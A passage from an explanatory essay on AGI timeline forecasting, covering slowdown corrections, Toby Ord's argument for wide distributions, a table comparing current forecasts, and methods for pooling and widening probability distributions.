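The conditional curve reaches 6% after one year, 37% after three and 50% after four. With a one-year delay, the probability after four years is therefore 37%. With the five-year delay or the ban, it is still 6%. The unconditional probability is 0.60 × 50% + 0.25 × 37% + 0.15 × 6%, or 40%.

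| AGI arrives within | As fast as feasible | Allowing for slowdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 22% | 16% |
| 4 years | 50% | 40% |
| 5 years | 60% | 49% |
| 10 years | 85% | 77% |

The median moves from 4 years to 5.1, almost as far as the overrun correction moved it. Their similar effects make the two corrections easy to confuse. A forecaster who applies one for work that proves slower than planned and the other for deliberate restraint gets a median of 6.7 years. But if the overrun factor was already meant to cover "regulation and so on", the forecaster has counted restraint twice.

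This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI is advancing. But companies and governments are more likely to intervene when AI looks powerful and dangerous, as OpenAI's pauses suggest. If the whole 40% chance of a slowdown falls on cases in which AGI would otherwise arrive within four years, the probability of AGI within four years drops to 31% instead of 40%. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of a slowdown separately for fast and slow progress, especially if most of the probability lies in the next few years.

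## How wide the distribution should be

Correcting a forecast for delays and pauses usually makes it wider as well as later. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the forecast should be wide even before these corrections. In the July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he gave a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from about 3 to about 100 years away.

Ord forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. He chose this event because it is the deadline for making AI safe. A reader objected that people could argue for years about whether an AI is able to take over the world. Ord replied that sharper definitions have their own problems. For example, forecasting when AI could do 99% of today's remote jobs requires working out how hard the last 1% are, and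 some of those may stay with humans only because a person must take legal responsibility.

Although Ord's interval spans nearly a century, his figures imply that AI is much more likely to arrive in some years than in others. The implied hazard rate is 3% to 4% a year for the first three years, about 6% from then until 2038 and less than 2% afterwards. This fits the reasons he gives in 80,000 Hours' transcript *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. Like Lifland, he expects computing power to grow more slowly from about 2030. If more computing power hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by 2035, he would suspect that AI needs new breakthroughs.

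### Disagreement as a reason for width

Ord's argument runs as follows:

1. Well-informed people still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, and there isn't enough evidence to settle the matter.
2. When two equally well-informed people disagree, each of them is the one further from the truth about half the time.
3. A narrow distribution gives almost no chance to the dates that other well-informed people expect.
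4. Many of those people hold wide distributions themselves.
5. A forecaster's own distribution should therefore be wide.

The argument is strongest against forecasters whose intervals don't overlap. If one person's 80% interval ends in 2032 and another's begins in 2035, at most one of them can contain the true date. That is a success rate of at most 50%, so at least one forecaster is overconfident. Different medians alone don't show overconfidence. For example, Kokotajlo's 80% interval in early 2026 included Ord's median and those of most people who expect AGI later than Ord does.

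*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation across all its questions together, not for AGI in particular. If the same held for AGI, and variation means variance, the panel's combined distribution would have a standard deviation √2, or 1.4, times that of a typical member. Widening the lognormal forecast with a median of 4 years by this factor to account for disagreement would change its 80% interval from 1.3–13 years to 0.8–20 years, even if the median were not moved towards other people's.

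Some of the disagreement is only about definitions, and a forecaster shouldn't widen a distribution because someone else is forecasting a different event. But Sarma and colleagues found that plenty of disagreement remains even when forecasters use the same definition. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes two researchers at Epoch AI who discussed when the US economy would grow by more than 5% a year. They had the same evidence but reached very different dates because they weighted particular AI abilities and historical patterns differently.

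Experts also share sources, so a hundred experts don't provide a hundred independent opinions. In a January episode, Wiblin (2026) described forecasts shifting together towards earlier dates in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and then towards later ones in the second half of the year. By August, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) was describing another swing towards earlier dates. Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

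Agreement between experts who rely on the same sources doesn't justify a narrower distribution, because if they all rely on the same misleading trend, their forecasts will be close together and all wrong. Suppose the errors of different experts have a correlation of 0.6. The differences between their forecasts then reflect only the part of the error that they don't share, so the standard deviation of the forecasts is √0.4, or 63%, of the standard deviation of the errors.

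Ord also gives a reason for a wide distribution that doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks. He used to feel that AI had perhaps one more benchmark to master before AGI, and now he wonders whether there could be ten. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. If AI had to master them one after another at that pace, AGI would arrive in 2028 with one benchmark left and in 2046 with ten. Better measurements of progress on the current benchmark wouldn't narrow that range.

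### Current forecasts compared

The table gives the newest available figures, ordered by median.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Conditions | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | October 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a Turing test | None | September 2027 | Middle half: September 2026 to November 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | No deliberate slowdown | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |
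| Metaculus, harder question | October 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | None | November 2030 | – |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | AI could take over the world and has doubled the speed of progress | None | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2042 | – |
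| Ege Erdil, Epoch AI co-founder | Cited by Ord in early 2026 | AI fully automates remote work | – | 2045 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Arrival before 2100 | 2047 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Arrival before 2100 | 2050 | Middle half: 2039 to 2065 |

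The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do them better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Different definitions explain some but not all of the gaps in the table. The event Ord forecasts is probably harder to reach than Erdil's, yet his median is seven years earlier. The conditions the forecasts assume also don't explain much of the gap between Ord and the AI Futures Project. Ord gives at least a 10% chance that deliberate choices, such as a global moratorium, will prevent AGI before 2040. By a rough calculation, leaving out those ten points would make his median only about a year and a half earlier.

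The condition matters more for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. They gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median of 2050 assumes this happens. Multiplying their conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two separate questions.

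Those experts may be underestimating near-term progress. They forecast that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview by 8 May. Their median year for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, yet reaching it would take only 1.4 more doublings, or less than six months if the horizon doubles every four months. This is a reason to give the panel less weight for the next few years, but it is weaker evidence about 2050 because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI.

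80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found none of them especially reliable, so it is hard to say whose forecasts deserve more weight.

### Averaging probabilities or log odds

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2032 a probability of 10% and another gives it 70%. Averaging the probabilities gives 40%. The other common rule is to average the log odds, which takes three steps:

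1. Convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p). This gives 0.111 and 2.33.
2. Take the natural logarithms, −2.20 and 0.85, and average them to get −0.67.
3. Convert back. The odds are e^(−0.67), or 0.51, and the probability is 0.51 / 1.51, or about 34%.

The result is the same as the geometric mean of the odds, which Adamczewski considered for the AI Impacts survey.

Averaging probabilities makes sense when the forecasters represent rival accounts of AI progress, one of which is right. If each account is equally likely to be right, the probability of AGI by 2032 is 40%, just as in a mixture of scenarios.

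Averaging log odds makes more sense when forecasters share the same basic explanation but misjudge the strength of the evidence in different ways. Under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale, so errors in judging their strength can cancel in the average. Averaging log odds also gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence, which helps only if the people making them know more.

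The rules also differ in how they handle news. Suppose something happens that is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2032 as if it isn't. Tripling the odds moves the two forecasters to 25% and 87.5%. Averaging log odds gives 60% whether the averaging comes before or after the update. Averaging probabilities gives 67% if the averaging comes first and 56% if the update does. For rival accounts, 67% is correct. The second forecaster thought the news twice as likely as the first did, so that account should now have two-thirds of the weight, and ⅓ × 25% + ⅔ × 87.5% is also 67%.

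A forecaster can combine whole distributions by applying either rule to the cumulative probability for each year. Averaging the log odds of the separate yearly probabilities doesn't work, because the results generally don't add up to 100%. In the next example, both forecasters have lognormal distributions with a σ of 0.9, but their medians are 5 and 20 years.

| | Median | 80% interval | AGI within 4 years |
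|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 5 years | 1.6 to 16 years | 40% |
| Second forecaster | 20 years | 6.3 to 63 years | 4% |
| Average of probabilities | 10 years | 2.3 to 44 years | 22% |
| Average of log odds | 10 years | 3.4 to 30 years | 14% |

Ord's conclusion depends on whether the forecasters average their probabilities or their log odds. If they average probabilities, their disagreement widens the combined interval, making its top 19 times its bottom, compared with 10 times for each forecaster alone. If they average log odds, the top is about 9 times the bottom, so their disagreement adds no width.

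Averaging probabilities seems better than averaging log odds for most AGI forecasts, because the largest disagreements are about which account is right, such as whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Averaging log odds is easier to defend when forecasters use the same model with slightly different inputs, as those at the AI Futures Project do.

Neither rule is right for forecasters with separate evidence. If two people both start at 50% and each moves to 70% because of evidence the other lacks, their combined evidence supports odds of 2.33 × 2.33 to 1, or 84%. If they both moved because of the same news, the answer is still 70%. AGI forecasters usually share most of their evidence, so they are closer to the second case. Many also defer to one another, so an average counts some opinions more than once. One commenter on Ord's essay tries to prevent this by publishing probabilities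 close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone.

### Doubt about one's own model

A model's distribution covers uncertainty about its inputs, but it leaves out the chance that the model itself is wrong. A forecaster can include that chance with one more mixture. If c is the probability that the model is roughly right, the cumulative probability is

F(t) = c × M(t) + (1 − c) × B(t),

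where M is the model's curve and B is what the forecaster would believe after learning that the model was wrong.

In August, Halstead cut the probability of Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. These cuts were judgements, but they match what the formula gives for a 25% chance that the model is wrong and fallback probabilities of 30% and 50% for those dates. Someone who thinks those fallback probabilities are too low should either make a smaller correction or assign a higher chance that the model is wrong.

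The late end of the interval depends heavily on the fallback, the distribution the forecaster uses if the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives the lognormal forecast with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.3 to 13 years. The forecaster gives the model a 75% chance of being right and otherwise uses Ord's distribution, assuming that both forecast the same event. The median rises to 5 years, and the interval becomes 1.4 to 25 years. A fallback with more probability on the next year or two would make the early end earlier, so doubt about a model isn't always a reason for later dates.

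### How "never" stretches the interval

An 80% interval ends when the cumulative probability of AGI reaches 90%. If the probability that AGI never arrives is n, the cumulative probability among the cases in which it does arrive must reach 0.9 / (1 − n) by then. For n = 5%, that is 94.7%, far out in the tail. The table uses a lognormal distribution for those cases, with a median of 12 years and a σ of 1.

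| Probability of "never" | Lower end | Median | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 years | 12.0 years | 43 years |
| 2% | 3.4 years | 12.3 years | 48 years |
| 5% | 3.4 years | 12.8 years | 61 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years | 13.4 years | 90 years |
| 10% | 3.5 years | 13.8 years | None |

Raising the probability of "never" from 5% to 10% delays the median by one year but moves the upper end of the 80% interval from 61 years to infinity. Few people can tell whether their own probability is 5% or 10%, so the upper end of a published 80% interval tells us very little about when the forecaster expects AGI. Ord's interval has an upper end only because he leaves about 10% for everything after the next hundred years, including "never". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts leave 20% for after 2100 or never, so an 80% interval for them has no upper end this century.

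The middle half of the distribution is less sensitive to the probability of "never". In the same example, raising that probability from 0% to 10% moves the upper end of the middle half from 24 years to 32. A forecaster can therefore report the quartiles and give the probability of "never" separately.

### Acting on early dates

People can hold a wide distribution and still prepare more for some dates than others. The commenter who avoids deferring in public accepts most of Ord's argument but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival, because it is more dangerous and fewer people are working on it now than will be later. Plans for the near future are also easier to make because less will have changed. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

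Ord agrees that work on early arrival has these advantages, and thinks governments give it far too little attention. But he objects to telling everyone to choose projects that produce results within a year or two. Writing a book takes about five years to have much effect. With a 20% chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, and even a 50% chance would only halve it. A new organisation or research field might do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quick project, which would easily make up for the loss.

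Their positions are closer than they sound. Suppose a one-year project does five units of good if transformative AI arrives within five years and one unit if it arrives later, while a five-year project does good only if it arrives later. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the one-year project is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8 units. The five-year project is worth more if it would do over 1.8 / 0.8, or 2.25, units of good when it finishes in time. With a 50% chance of early arrival, it would have to do over 6. Both figures are well below 10, so Ord and the commenter should both support an exceptional long project, and would disagree only about those that would do between 2.25 and 6 units.

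Ord doesn't think each person has to prepare for every date, as long as somebody is preparing for each one. He gives the example of a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because a year is too short to build anything that would divert the lava. It should also start building those defenses now, in case the eruption is ten years away.
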